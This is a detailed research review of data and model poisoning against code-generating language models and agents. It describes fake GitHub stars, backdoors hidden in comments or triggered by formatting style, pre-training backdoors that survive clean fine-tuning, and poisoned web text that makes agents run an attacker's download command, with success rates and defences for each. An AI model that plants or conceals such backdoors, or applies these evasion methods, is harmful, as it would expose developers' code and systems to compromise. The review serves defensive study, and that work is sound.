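The poisoned files have no effect unless the developer collects them. An attacker can buy stars to make a GitHub repository look popular enough for a developer to choose, and the market for these stars has grown since 2020. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched the site's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for suspicious behaviour, such as groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within a few weeks of each other. It found 6 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories that had apparently run campaigns to obtain them.

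In July 2024, sellers charged between $0.10 and $2.00 per fake star. At those prices, the 600 stars that put a project among the top 5,000 in Python in 2020 would have cost between $60 and $1,200. Fake-star activity also peaked that month, when about one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign.

The same study found that about 90% of the repositories with campaigns had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of similar repositories, and that 84% had been active for less than ten days. A developer who collected code a few months after a campaign would therefore miss most of them. Many of the deleted repositories had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools, and He and colleagues conclude that most were probably traps to spread malware to people. They report no campaign aimed at training data. An attacker with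 that aim would presumably build a longer-lasting repository, or could avoid the market by adding files to one that is already popular.

The value of bought stars today depends on how developers select training code. An attacker doesn't need stars if a developer takes nearly all public code, and stars may not be enough if the developer filters for quality or security. The research offers little information about how developers choose. Academic datasets still use stars. Gao and colleagues, following an earlier study, took more than a million Python files from repositories with at least 100 stars, a threshold that would cost between $10 and $200 to reach. In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) say that developers of large language models prioritize the size and variety of their data over checking it, but this is background, and they did not examine any company's filters. None of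 these studies describes the selection rules behind a current commercial model.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes another route, in which an ordinary user influences later training through the preferences that a developer collects from users. One experiment used this attack to push a model towards Python code that skips the check on a website's identity. The model then chose the insecure version over a secure one 53% of the time. This is close to a coin toss, so the attack seems to have removed the model's preference for secure code without creating a strong preference for insecure code. The result is still worrying because the attacker needs no access to the training files.

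### Cases outside research

None of these studies documents a completion model outside research that someone deliberately backdoored. Two cases come close in different ways.

In November 2024, a man asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a cryptocurrency token through a particular trading site. The site had no official interface for such scripts. ChatGPT produced code that sent his wallet's private key to an address run by criminals, and he lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it. Chen and colleagues report that the criminals had spread false documentation for this address across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers use. It is unclear whether ChatGPT had learned the address in training or found it in a live web search.

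Chen and colleagues tested how common the problem was by having language models write ordinary programming requests based on the text of known scam pages. Four models from 2024 included a malicious web address in 4.24% of the code they wrote for these requests. The researchers then gave seven models from 2025 a set of 1,377 requests that had misled all four, and the newer models produced malicious code for 12.9–47.3% of the requests. These rates don't apply to everyday programming, because the requests were based on scam pages and the second set contained only requests that had already misled the earlier models.

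The study excluded search tools and other outside sources, so the addresses probably came from training data. That would make this the closest known real-world equivalent of data poisoning, since criminals published false material and models reproduced it. However, the criminals may have written it only to deceive people. There is also no evidence of a planted trigger, beyond a model's general tendency to repeat training material on a subject when asked about it.

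The other case has something like a trigger but no sign of an attacker. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Its code had serious flaws in 19% of cases. This rose to 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the task.

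The evidence for that figure is fairly weak. The difference amounts to about 20 answers out of 250 for each wording, and CrowdStrike, a security company, tried 121 wordings. However, the company reports statistically significant effects for several politically sensitive subjects. Its researchers suggest that political training gave certain words negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. They think it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. If they are right, a model can behave as though it has a backdoor even when nobody planted one.

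### What would prove poisoning

An investigator could therefore start with a strange pattern of suggestions but would need more evidence. To test for a targeted attack, the investigator could change only the text at the top of a file and see whether the suggested encryption mode changes. A switch from CBC to ECB at near certainty would be much stronger evidence than an increase of eight percentage points, but it would not show how the model acquired the link between the text and the mode.

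Gao and colleagues developed CodeTracer to find the training files responsible for an insecure suggestion that a user has reported. A language model first writes a structured description of the insecure behaviour. CodeTracer then retrieves the training files with the most similar code, and the language model checks whether each one behaves in the same insecure way. The researchers report high accuracy and few false positives, including against attacks designed to evade the tool.

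But CodeTracer assumes that the suggestion came from a backdoor and looks for files that match the suggestion, which can include files where an honest programmer used ECB. The developer could test whether the suspect files caused the behaviour by retraining the model without them and checking whether the insecure suggestions disappear. Retraining would be quick for a model as small as GPT-2, but for a large current model it would be practical only if the files were added during fine-tuning.

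Proof of intent would have to come from the files' history. Honest mistakes should be scattered across unrelated projects and years. Hundreds of near-identical files from a few new accounts, with bought stars and another company's copyright notice, would be hard to explain as honest mistakes. With model poisoning, the developer's data would contain no such files, and the investigator would need a trusted earlier copy of the weights for comparison.

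The developer has nearly all of this evidence. Outsiders can test a model's suggestions and search public repositories, but they usually can't find out which files the developer used, and the attacker may have deleted the original files long before anyone looks.

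## Poisoned completion models whose payload or trigger is hard to see

Scanning the training files for known insecure code should stop the attack that Schuster and colleagues described, because its poisoned files contain the payload as ordinary code. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) tested this in *TrojanPuzzle* on a version with a different payload, and one existing rule in Semgrep, a program that searches code for insecure patterns, found every poisoned file.

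Later attackers have tried to hide the payload from whoever filters the training data. Other attackers hide the trigger, so that it looks ordinary in a programmer's file. The two methods need different defences, because a filter on the training data does not check what a programmer types into the finished model.

### Payloads that scanners skip

Programmers explain their code in comments, and Python programmers often describe a function in a block of text called a docstring. Neither runs as code, so security scanners usually ignore both. But a completion model trains on the whole file by predicting each piece of text from what comes before, so it learns from code inside a comment or docstring as well as from code that runs.

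COVERT, the simpler of two attacks that Aghakhani and colleagues designed, exploits this difference. The attacker puts the insecure examples in comments or docstrings, where the scanner skips them but the model still learns from them. The model later suggests the payload in working code, though it could easily have learned to write the payload only inside comments.

A developer can still catch COVERT by searching the full text of every file, comments included, for the insecure code. The other attack, TrojanPuzzle, evades that search too, because the attacker leaves part of the payload out of the poisoned data and teaches the model to copy the missing part from the programmer's own file.

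TrojanPuzzle teaches a model to copy a word from the programmer's code into its completion, so the model can write a phrase it has never seen. A model could learn a similar rule from letters. Suppose it trains on letters that begin "My name is Ana" and end "Yours, Ana", and on similar letters from Ben and Chloe. It learns to sign each letter with the name at the top. If a new letter begins "My name is Zadie", the model will probably end it with "Yours, Zadie", although that phrase appears nowhere in its training data.

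### What concealment costs the attacker

Aghakhani and colleagues tested both attacks on CodeGen models with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. They fine-tuned each model on 80,000 Python files, 160 of them poisoned (0.2%). The payloads covered four types of vulnerability:

- Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run a script in the browser of someone who visits a web page.
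- Path traversal lets a user open files outside the folder that a program meant to share.
- Unsafe deserialisation lets stored data run commands when a program loads it.
- SQL injection lets text from a user change the instructions that a program sends to its database.

For each type, the researchers took 40 real files that the model had not trained on and cut them off just before the relevant line. The attack succeeded on a file if at least one of the model's first ten suggestions contained the exact payload. These are the average success rates, in per cent, over the four types and three passes through the training data:

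| Model and training set | Suggestions counted | Plain attack | COVERT | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million, 80,000 files | 10 | 41.88 | 41.25 | 20.42 |
| 350 million, 80,000 files | 50 | 56.88 | 54.58 | 38.54 |
| 350 million, 160,000 files | 10 | 36.25 | 34.79 | 20.0 |
| 2.7 billion, 80,000 files | 10 | 35.42 | 34.58 | 18.54 |

In these tests, moving the payload into comments barely lowered the attack's success rate, while leaving out part of the payload roughly halved it. TrojanPuzzle still did much better than chance. Before any fine-tuning, the smaller model included a payload in its first ten suggestions for an average of 3.75% of the files, all of them in the path traversal and SQL injection tests.

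A programmer who looks at only one suggestion would see the payload less often than the table shows. The researchers also tried three temperature settings and reported the result that was best for the attacker.

Doubling the training set with clean files, while keeping the number of poisoned files at 160, made little difference. This fits the evidence that the number of poisoned samples often matters more than their share of the data. More training weakened the attacks, as it had for one of the summarisers that Wang and colleagues tested. On path traversal, COVERT's success rate fell from 77.5% after two passes through the data to 50% after ten, and TrojanPuzzle's fell from 52.5% to 17.5%.

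The attacks worked best for path traversal and unsafe deserialisation, whose payloads already appeared 504 and 87 times in the team's 18,310 repositories. The models were slower to learn the cross-site scripting payload, which appeared only seven times. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute the difference to this rarity. If they are right, these attacks work better when the payload is a mistake that programmers already make more often.

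A newer comparison by Gao and colleagues suggests that hiding code in comments makes an attack less effective. They tested the same attacks on a CodeGen model with three payloads and a fixed line of text as the trigger. With 20 poisoned files, the plain attack succeeded on 52–89% of prompts and COVERT on 35–76%, a drop of 13–24 percentage points depending on the payload. TrojanPuzzle succeeded on only 17–23% with 140 files. The two studies used different triggers and counted success differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but TrojanPuzzle was clearly the weakest attack in both.

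TrojanPuzzle also depends on the programmer's file containing the missing part of the payload, in a place from which the model has learned to copy it. Aghakhani and colleagues chose parts that often appear there anyway. In their data, 98% of the relevant files for cross-site scripting met this condition, as did 92% for unsafe deserialisation and 88% for path traversal, but only 37% for SQL injection. An attacker can't use the method for a payload whose suspicious part never appears in the victim's code.

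The paper's reviewers raised this limitation and asked for an example involving improper input validation, where a program fails to check what a user sends it. The researchers replied that they had found no suitable real code to test. They said the attack should work on invented examples, but they did not try it.

The usual quality tests would not have exposed either attack. Poisoning did not make the models worse at predicting ordinary code. After three passes, the small poisoned models solved about three percentage points fewer problems in 50 attempts than a clean model on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, while the larger poisoned models solved about three points more. A developer could infer very little from differences of around five problems in opposite directions.

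### What filtering misses and what it would cost

Scanners miss a lot of insecure code even when nobody has hidden it. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, ran Semgrep on 1,200 short Python examples, each paired with an English description. When 60 of them contained insecure code, Semgrep found 35, missed 25 and wrongly flagged 80 clean examples. With 240 poisoned examples, it found 62%. Spectral signatures and activation clustering did worse, with best F1 scores of 0.34 and 0.40, compared with 0.70 for Semgrep.

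Improta's percentages are averages over many kinds of flaw, so a scanner won't necessarily find about 60% of the files in a given attack. An attacker usually plants one payload many times, so a scanner may find every copy if it has the right rule, as Semgrep did for the plain attack, or none if it doesn't. Scanning is still worthwhile because it forces the attacker to avoid well-known mistakes or take the trouble to hide them.

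Some payloads contain no vulnerability for a security scanner to find. Aghakhani and colleagues imagine a cloud company that poisons a model to recommend its own software libraries over a competitor's, and the suggested code could be secure. CodeBreaker, a 2024 attack that Gao and colleagues included in their comparison, shows that an attacker can also disguise insecure suggestions so that vulnerability detectors miss them.

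COVERT and TrojanPuzzle both place their insecure examples in comments, so a developer could have stopped both attacks, as the researchers tested them, by removing every comment and docstring from the training data. But this would make the model worse at following descriptions. Models learn from docstrings how English descriptions correspond to working code, and programmers rely on this skill when they describe what they want and let the model write it. HumanEval tests the same skill. Aghakhani and colleagues cite earlier work on the importance of comments for code suggestion, but they did not measure how much worse a model would perform without them.

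A developer has less drastic options:

| Filter | Effect on COVERT | Effect on TrojanPuzzle | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan only code that runs | Misses it | Misses it | Some clean files |
| Search all text for known insecure code | Finds known payloads | Misses the incomplete payload | Warnings and examples that mention insecure code |
| Remove code from comments, keep plain English | Should remove it | Should remove it | Usage examples and old code that programmers have disabled |
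| Remove all comments and docstrings | Removes it | Removes it | Much of the link between descriptions and code |

Removing only the code from comments looks like the best compromise, but none of these studies tried it. A filter would need to recognise code reliably within ordinary text, and some docstrings don't make sense without their examples.

Removing duplicates might also have weakened the attacks. Aghakhani and colleagues made their 160 poisoned files from ten originals. For the plain attack and COVERT they used 16 identical copies of each, so a developer who deleted exact duplicates would have kept only ten poisoned files. TrojanPuzzle needs copies that differ slightly, which only a search for near-duplicates would find. They argue that an attacker could make the copies less alike, but they tested neither deduplication nor this way of evading it. Ten different files might be enough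 for some payloads, given what Gao and colleagues achieved with 20.

If the filter fails, a developer can still use CodeTracer to search the data after a user reports an insecure suggestion. In tests by Gao and colleagues, it missed about 1% of COVERT's files and 2–3% of TrojanPuzzle's. It can find an incomplete payload because it doesn't need an exact match. It also flagged between 26 and 60 clean files out of 80,000. Losing so few files matters little, but for COVERT most of the flagged files were clean. The larger weakness is that somebody has to recognise the suggestion as insecure before the search can begin.

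### Formatting as a trigger

Filtering doesn't protect a programmer who downloads an attacker's finished model. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) used model poisoning to plant a backdoor triggered by the way a programmer lays out code.

The main trigger in the study was the style of Yapf, a Python formatter. Many programmers use formatters, which automatically adjust spacing and line breaks to match a standard style without changing what the code does. If a programmer uses Yapf and then asks the poisoned model to complete a function, the trigger is already spread through the whole file. The attacker doesn't have to insert it, and there is no odd word for a reader to notice.

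Among the most popular Python projects on GitHub that accept contributions, 68% require contributors to follow a style of this kind. In a plain-language summary of *Poison with Style* for the ICML conference, the researchers call the trigger "essentially invisible". Anyone who opens the file can see the layout but has no reason to find it suspicious.

The attacker in this study has far more control than one who can only publish files, but has to persuade people to use an unfamiliar model:

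| | COVERT and TrojanPuzzle | *Poison with Style* |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
| What the attacker has to achieve | A developer collects the poisoned files | Programmers install the attacker's model |
| Control over training | None | Complete |
| Poisoned examples in the main tests | 160 | About 6,800–16,400 for each vulnerability |
| People at risk | Anyone who uses the developer's model | Users of the attacker's model whose code has the chosen style |

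Tran and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes a poisoned model on a site such as Hugging Face and advertises it as a secure assistant that matches each programmer's style. The advertisement is partly true, because the attacker first fine-tunes an open model on about 100,000 real scripts in five styles so that it learns to tell them apart. The attacker then fine-tunes it again on equal numbers of insecure examples with the trigger style and secure examples without it. The secure examples serve the same purpose as the "good" examples in the targeted attacks by Schuster and colleagues.

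It is unclear whether an attacker could plant this backdoor by data poisoning. When the researchers mixed the two datasets and trained a smaller model on them in a single round, it wrote no more insecure code than before. However, most of its results were within a tenth of a percentage point of the original model's. The training may have had almost no effect, in which case the test provides little evidence about data poisoning.

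### Success rates and false triggers

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers made a separate poisoned version for each of five vulnerabilities and asked it to complete functions in real scripts related to that vulnerability. CodeQL, a program that analyses code for security flaws, then judged the results. The table gives the percentage of completions that it found vulnerable:

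| Vulnerability | Yapf style, original model | Yapf style, poisoned model | Unformatted code, original model | Unformatted code, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 3.4 | 90.9 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Path traversal | 3.5 | 64.8 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Command injection | 0 | 80.9 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.3 | 95.2 | 1.2 | 9.5 |
| SQL injection | 4.2 | 35.3 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

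Command injection lets a user's text run as a command on the computer. The last column shows the false trigger rate, which is the share of completions that were insecure without the trigger. It was highest for cross-site scripting, at nearly one in ten.

The 95% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from a test on scripts that a language model wrote. Success rates on these scripts ranged from 67% to 95%, and false trigger rates from 3% to 25%. The backdoor probably didn't cause most of those false triggers, because the original model also wrote vulnerable code for 2–29% of the same scripts when they were unformatted. The attack also worked on three other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, though on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model it produced SQL injection only 27.5% of the time.

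The study measured false trigger rates only on unformatted code, so they don't cover the many programmers who use a formatter other than Yapf, such as Black. A backdoor that reacted to any neatly formatted file would affect far more people and be easier to discover. Yapf also favoured the attacker because its style is the most distinctive of the five. When Black was the trigger, the false trigger rate for command injection on the generated scripts rose from 24% to 48%.

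On 1,000 randomly chosen scripts in Yapf style, the model poisoned for cross-site scripting wrote code with that flaw 83% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Many of those scripts presumably had little to do with web pages, so suggesting web code might also make the backdoor conspicuous to the programmer.

The poisoned models were also worse at ordinary programming. The abstract reports a loss of less than 5% on two standard tests, but the detailed results show larger drops. On HumanEval, the original model solved 85.4% of the problems at the first attempt, and the poisoned versions solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, every poisoned version scored at least six points lower than the original. A programmer who compared the download with the original model would probably notice the difference, but many people may never compare them.

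### Defences against the style trigger

Prompting the poisoned model to write secure code changed its success rate on each vulnerability by at most 0.4 percentage points.

Further training did slightly better. Tran and colleagues tried two methods on a smaller poisoned model, CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat. One was ordinary fine-tuning on 8,000 secure scripts. The other was BEEAR, which searches for changes to a model's internal representations that cause unsafe output and trains the model to resist them. These are the success rates on triggered prompts, in per cent:

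| Vulnerability | No defence | Fine-tuning | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 97.6 | 97.8 | 93.4 |
| Path traversal | 85.8 | 81.9 | 81.8 |
| Command injection | 90.7 | 82.3 | 87.8 |
| Cross-site scripting | 85.8 | 84.6 | 80.7 |
| SQL injection | 72.4 | 60.2 | 57.8 |

The paper reports that success stayed above 80% for every vulnerability after BEEAR, but this is wrong for SQL injection. The backdoor still survived in every case. Fine-tuning made the model less safe in one respect, raising the share of unformatted prompts that led to command injection from 22% to 42%.

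Checking the model's suggestions is more promising than the paper implies. The researchers emphasise that CodeShield, Meta's scanner, detected none of the input-validation, path-traversal or cross-site-scripting flaws and only about 74% of the command-injection flaws. But they counted an attack as successful only if CodeQL flagged the completed script, so a programmer who ran CodeQL with the same rules before releasing the software would have caught every successful attack they reported. An attacker could try to train a model on flaws that CodeQL misses, but these experiments don't show how well that would work.

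Another possible defence is to change the code's style before the model sees it. Altering a few of Yapf's settings lowered the attack's success rate for input validation only from about 97% to about 91%, and an attacker who included altered styles in the training kept it above 98%. The researchers changed at most five settings, so converting the whole file to a different standard style would be a stronger test. The programmer could convert the result back afterwards without changing what the code does.

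## Backdoors planted in pre-training that survive later training

Developers who download a pre-trained code model usually fine-tune it for a task such as finding defects or translating Java into C#, often on a dataset small enough to check. Clean fine-tuning data doesn't guarantee a clean model, because the pre-trained model may already contain a backdoor. In several experiments, the backdoor still worked after fine-tuning on clean data.

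### Why fine-tuning may leave a backdoor alone

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, θ, to reduce its average error on the developer's examples:

L(θ) = average of loss(F_θ(x), y) over all clean pairs (x, y)

A backdoored model returns r(y) on triggered inputs t(x). If the trigger never occurs in the clean data, L(θ) contains no term for these inputs. The model can keep giving the attacker's answer to them without increasing its error, so training does not directly penalize the backdoor. The backdoor can weaken only as a side effect of other changes that training makes to the model.

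Rare words make especially durable triggers. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment. Fine-tuning mainly adjusts the embeddings of words in the training data, so a word that never appears there keeps roughly the embedding the attacker gave it. *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses rare words as triggers in English text for this reason. A dead-code trigger is less protected from fine-tuning because its parts, such as "if" and "sqrt", also appear in clean code, though hardly ever in that combination.

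The rest of the model's weights process both triggered and clean inputs, so large changes to them can destroy a backdoor. The same researchers tested this by fine-tuning a backdoored copy of PLBART to repair short Java functions at five learning rates. At the two highest, 0.0005 and 0.001, the attack's success rate fell sharply within about 1,000 training steps. At 0.00002 and 0.00005, which are typical for such models, it fell at first and then levelled off at nearly 65%. A developer could raise the learning rate to remove a backdoor, but this might also erase useful knowledge from pre-training. The experiment tracked only the attack's success, so it didn't measure that loss.

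Survival also depends on how much of the model the developer retrains and how unfamiliar the new data is. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) studied image-recognition models with backdoors that become active when a developer fine-tunes the model on clean data. They report that earlier attacks of this type often fail when the developer retrains the whole model, but that their own reached success rates of up to 97% under those conditions. The new attack plants the backdoor and then trains the model to hide it. They did not test code models, but if the method works on them, a developer who checked a download before fine-tuning it might find nothing wrong.

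### What each route requires

An attacker can reach a pre-trained model in three ways:

| Route | What the attacker controls | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered download | The training process and the final weights | Developers who choose the attacker's model |
| Poisoned data for a code encoder | Some of the files that another developer collects | A backdoor that forms during the developer's own training |
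| Poisoned web text for a general model | Some of the pages that another developer collects | A backdoor that forms in the same way and survives several further stages of training |

An encoder is a model that turns code into a list of numbers for other software to use. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) separates the first two routes in the same way. In its example, the attacker's target is a road sign, and the attacker either trains the image encoder or leaves poisoned images online for the encoder's developer to gather.

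### One download with seven triggers

Li, Liu and colleagues believed they were the first to plant backdoors in code models during pre-training. Earlier attackers had poisoned the data for one task. In their attack, the attacker publishes a model without knowing what each user will train it to do, so the backdoors have to work for many tasks.

The researchers started with the public versions of PLBART and CodeT5, both small and old by current standards. They trained each for another 100,000 steps on an even mixture of clean and poisoned samples, which took 60 hours for PLBART and 100 for CodeT5 on four graphics cards. The attack requires someone who trains the model and can therefore choose any mixture, because an attacker who could only contribute data could not realistically control half of it.

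For tasks that produce code, the attack used three changes that could break almost any program. One trigger made the model insert a faulty piece of code, another made it leave out a statement, and a third made it swap an operator, such as "equal to" for "not equal to". These targets are dynamic because the output should match the correct code apart from the one change. During pre-training, the model was trained to fill gaps in code and to write code from descriptions. When a sample contained a trigger, the answer in the training data contained the corresponding change. The attack used two separate triggers, both rare words, for code written from English descriptions.

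Classification needed a different method because the attacker doesn't know the labels in advance. PLBART and CodeT5 represent a whole function by a list of numbers, h, at its final position. The researchers trained the models to make every number in h equal to 1 when one trigger was present and −1 when another was present. They also kept h close to its original value for clean code. Suppose a developer later adds a simple classifier that computes

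w · h + b

and chooses between two labels by the sign of the result. If the numbers in w add up to s, one trigger gives s + b and the other gives −s + b. These have opposite signs whenever s is further from zero than b, so each trigger selects a different label. The attacker can't predict which trigger will give which label, but could find out by trying both on the finished system.

After fine-tuning on clean data, the two classification triggers worked on 98–100% of inputs in both defect detection and duplicate-code detection. One trigger produced "true" and the other "false" almost every time, so ordinary misclassification can't explain the result.

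Results for code generation were more mixed. For CodeT5, the success rates in per cent were:

| Task | Insert faulty code | Delete a statement | Change an operator | Same attacks, with the rest of the function correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C# | 96.2 | 87.1 | 66.5 | 31.9–55.2 |
| C# to Java | 99.8 | 57.8 | 59.6 | 33.9–61.3 |
| Repair of short functions | 66.2 | 80.1 | 38.1 | 8.2–18.5 |
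| Repair of medium-length functions | 64.3 | 86.5 | 66.6 | 3.6–6.2 |
| English to Java | 83.8 | Not tested | 14.1 | 6.0–11.7 |

The last column is low partly because the tasks were hard for these models. Without a trigger, the backdoored CodeT5 reproduced the reference answer for only 6.6% of the medium-length repairs. This column probably understates the danger, because working code can differ from the reference. The other columns overstate it, because a programmer is likely to reject a function that is also broken in other ways.

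After fine-tuning, the backdoored models performed about as well on clean inputs as the original models did. The researchers tried two defences on PLBART before fine-tuning. Fine-pruning half of one layer lowered the success rate of inserted code in Java-to-C# translation only from 94% to 88%, though it reduced operator changes in short repairs from 37% to 14%. Replacing the final layers' weights with random ones stopped almost all insertions and operator changes but did little against deletions, and the classification triggers still worked on 80–100% of inputs. It also reduced exact matches in translation by about ten percentage points.

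The classification backdoor doesn't activate if the developer trains the model to write its answer as a word instead of using a separate classifier, because the software then never uses h in the way the attacker planned. The inserted code was also easy to notice because it was an infinite loop. Li, Liu and colleagues considered their attack less harmful than attacks aimed at a particular task, such as the one Schuster and colleagues used to produce insecure completions.

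### Backdoored encoders and clean fine-tuning data

The later study *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!*, from the software-engineering conference ICSE in 2026, focuses on encoders such as CodeBERT. It criticises earlier attacks for assuming that an attacker can poison the fine-tuning data and that developers will unknowingly use it. In its scenario, the attacker poisons an encoder and publishes it. Users fine-tune the encoder on clean datasets, and the resulting models inherit the backdoor.

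The researchers tested the attack on three popular pre-trained models and three software-engineering tasks. It succeeded 91.62% of the time on average and reduced performance by 1.26%, a drop they consider too small for users to notice. This average can hide large differences between tasks, as the multi-target results did, but it is strong evidence that clean fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor from an encoder.

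Popular defences did not flag triggers in the models' inputs. Searching the fine-tuning data would not help either, even with the spectral-signature methods that worked on some poisoned summarisation data, because the user's dataset contains no poisoned samples.

The attacker in this study releases the encoder, as in the multi-target attack, so the results are evidence about tampered downloads. They don't show that someone could plant the same backdoor by publishing poisoned files for another developer to collect.

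That would probably be harder, because in much of pre-training the model restores hidden parts of a file, so the correct answer is always the original text. An attacker who only contributes files can't attach a false label or description to a triggered function, as the attacks on summarisers do. They also can't force h to take a chosen value, because that requires changing the training process. They could still publish files in which the trigger and the target occur together. Some models also train on functions paired with their descriptions, and the attacker could write both. This makes the route plausible for code encoders, but neither study tested it.

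### Half a million documents on the web

Hu and colleagues tested an attacker who can only publish text and knows nothing about the model's design, the rest of its training data or the format of its later conversations. Their main experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Experiments with 50,000 poisoned documents or fewer gave weak results, but they used the less effective of two kinds of trigger.

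The target was again a command to download and run the attacker's program. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page or a support ticket. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. People at that company might use such paths every day, so the attacker wouldn't need to insert anything after the model's release.

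The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned text. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations stated the link between trigger and command as fact, in documents that looked like ordinary technical writing, such as change logs and forum answers. A language model wrote both kinds on a wide range of subjects.

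After pre-training, each model went through three stages of clean training. The first was fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples of instructions, shell commands and safe replies. The second trained the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, and the third rewarded it for solving shell tasks. With declarations as the poison, the attack success rates after all three stages, in per cent, were:

| Model size (parameters) | Rare characters, single attempt | Rare characters, at least once in 32 | Company path, single attempt | Company path, at least once in 32 |
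|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 13.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.4 | 4.0 | 10.9 | 51.9 |
| 4 billion | 1.8 | 10.5 | 50.9 | 92.7 |

The abstract's figure of roughly 92% is based on 32 attempts at each request. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the right measure because an agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. For one user making one request, the risk was closer to 51%.

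Repeated attempts also help less than they would if each had the same independent 1.8% chance of success. In that case, about 44% of requests would succeed at least once in 32 attempts. The actual figure for rare characters was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a small group of requests.

Demonstrations were far less effective than declarations. In the largest model, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts for 3.2% of requests with a company path and for essentially none with rare characters. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a learned pattern of replies but don't contradict a false fact, so the model can still apply that fact in a new format. They didn't test this explanation separately. Some of the gap may also exist because the demonstrations came in 20 styles and the declarations in 50.

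### How much survived post-training

The clean stages made the backdoor more visible. Just after pre-training, the largest model produced the command for 30.2% of requests with a company path, with 32 attempts at each. The rate rose to 92.0% after the first clean stage and was 91.3% and 92.7% after the next two. With rare characters, it rose from 0.4% to 13.1%, then was 13.8% and 10.5%. The researchers attribute the initial rise to format, since a model fresh from pre-training has not yet been trained to act as an assistant and so rarely uses the false fact it has learned. Testing only the pre-trained model could therefore greatly underestimate the danger.

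The last two stages were a fairly weak test of whether the backdoor would survive. One used 9,369 pairs of answers and the other only 200 tasks, and no stage had a learning rate above 0.00004, which is within the range where PLBART's backdoor also survived. These experiments don't show whether the backdoor would survive the much longer post-training that a large developer may use.

Hu and colleagues ran each main experiment with three random seeds, and the results varied widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and company paths, success ranged from 24% to 84%. Average success rose with model size for both triggers, so they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, though this extrapolates far beyond the 4 billion parameters they tested.

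Several control tests support the claim that the poison caused the behaviour. Unpoisoned models never wrote the attacker's command, even when the trigger was present. Poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger, and their ordinary performance was about the same as the unpoisoned models'. The company trigger also worked equally well on paths that were not in the poisoned documents.

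The controls leave some doubt about what activated the company-path backdoor. The test requests asked the agent to set up software, and one example mentioned a remote setup script, so downloading and running a program was already a natural response. The trigger-free controls came from a general set of shell tasks and from the rare-character tests, where the researchers had excluded requests to download or install things because such requests might act as triggers themselves. A useful further control would be the same setup requests with another company's name in the path. Without it, part of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% could come from the type of request.

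### When the model runs the command itself

An insecure suggestion from a completion model does no harm until a programmer accepts it, the code goes into use and somebody exploits the flaw. A reviewer or a scanner may catch it before then. But an agent can run the attacker's program within seconds, with whatever access to files and passwords the user has given it.

The attacker can also change the payload after training without altering the model. A completion model's payload is fixed when training ends, but the command in this attack only fetches whatever is at the attacker's address. The attacker can leave a harmless program there for months and then replace it.

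The rare-character trigger resembles prompt injection because the attacker has to place text where the agent will read it. But the text contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions in web pages would probably miss it. A company path used as a trigger would be even harder to filter because the agent may need the path to do its job.

Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking what the agent is about to do. The user can run the agent in an isolated environment, limit its permissions, require approval for risky commands or have another model screen them. They didn't test these measures against the backdoor. They searched the agents' output for the command and had another language model judge whether a sample of the commands would work. For declarations, it judged that 98.5% of the commands from company-path requests would work, and 93.7% of those from rare-character requests.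 A rule that blocks commands from running freshly downloaded programs should stop this attack, but it would also block some legitimate installations.

Such a rule would not stop an agent from writing subtly insecure code into the project it is editing. Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command and regard backdoors that adapt their flaws to each project as an open question.

### Realism and strength of evidence

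A tampered download is the easiest of the three attacks to carry out, because anyone with a few graphics cards can train the model and publish it. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article by the security company AISLE, describes PoisonGPT, which its makers altered to give false information and uploaded to a public site, where it looked like the genuine model. AISLE says that such attacks have already happened "in the wild", but PoisonGPT was a demonstration, so it shows only that a convincing fake can reach a public site. The attacker's main difficulty is persuading developers to choose the fake over a well-known model. The evidence that the backdoor then survives later training is good for small code models. Two separate studies found high success rates, and the formatting backdoor that Tran and colleagues planted in larger models provides further support.

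Poisoning the training data for a code encoder would not require the victim to download a suspicious model, since the victim could build the encoder themselves. But the evidence for this attack is the weakest of the three, because it comes from image encoders and from code encoders that the attacker trained.

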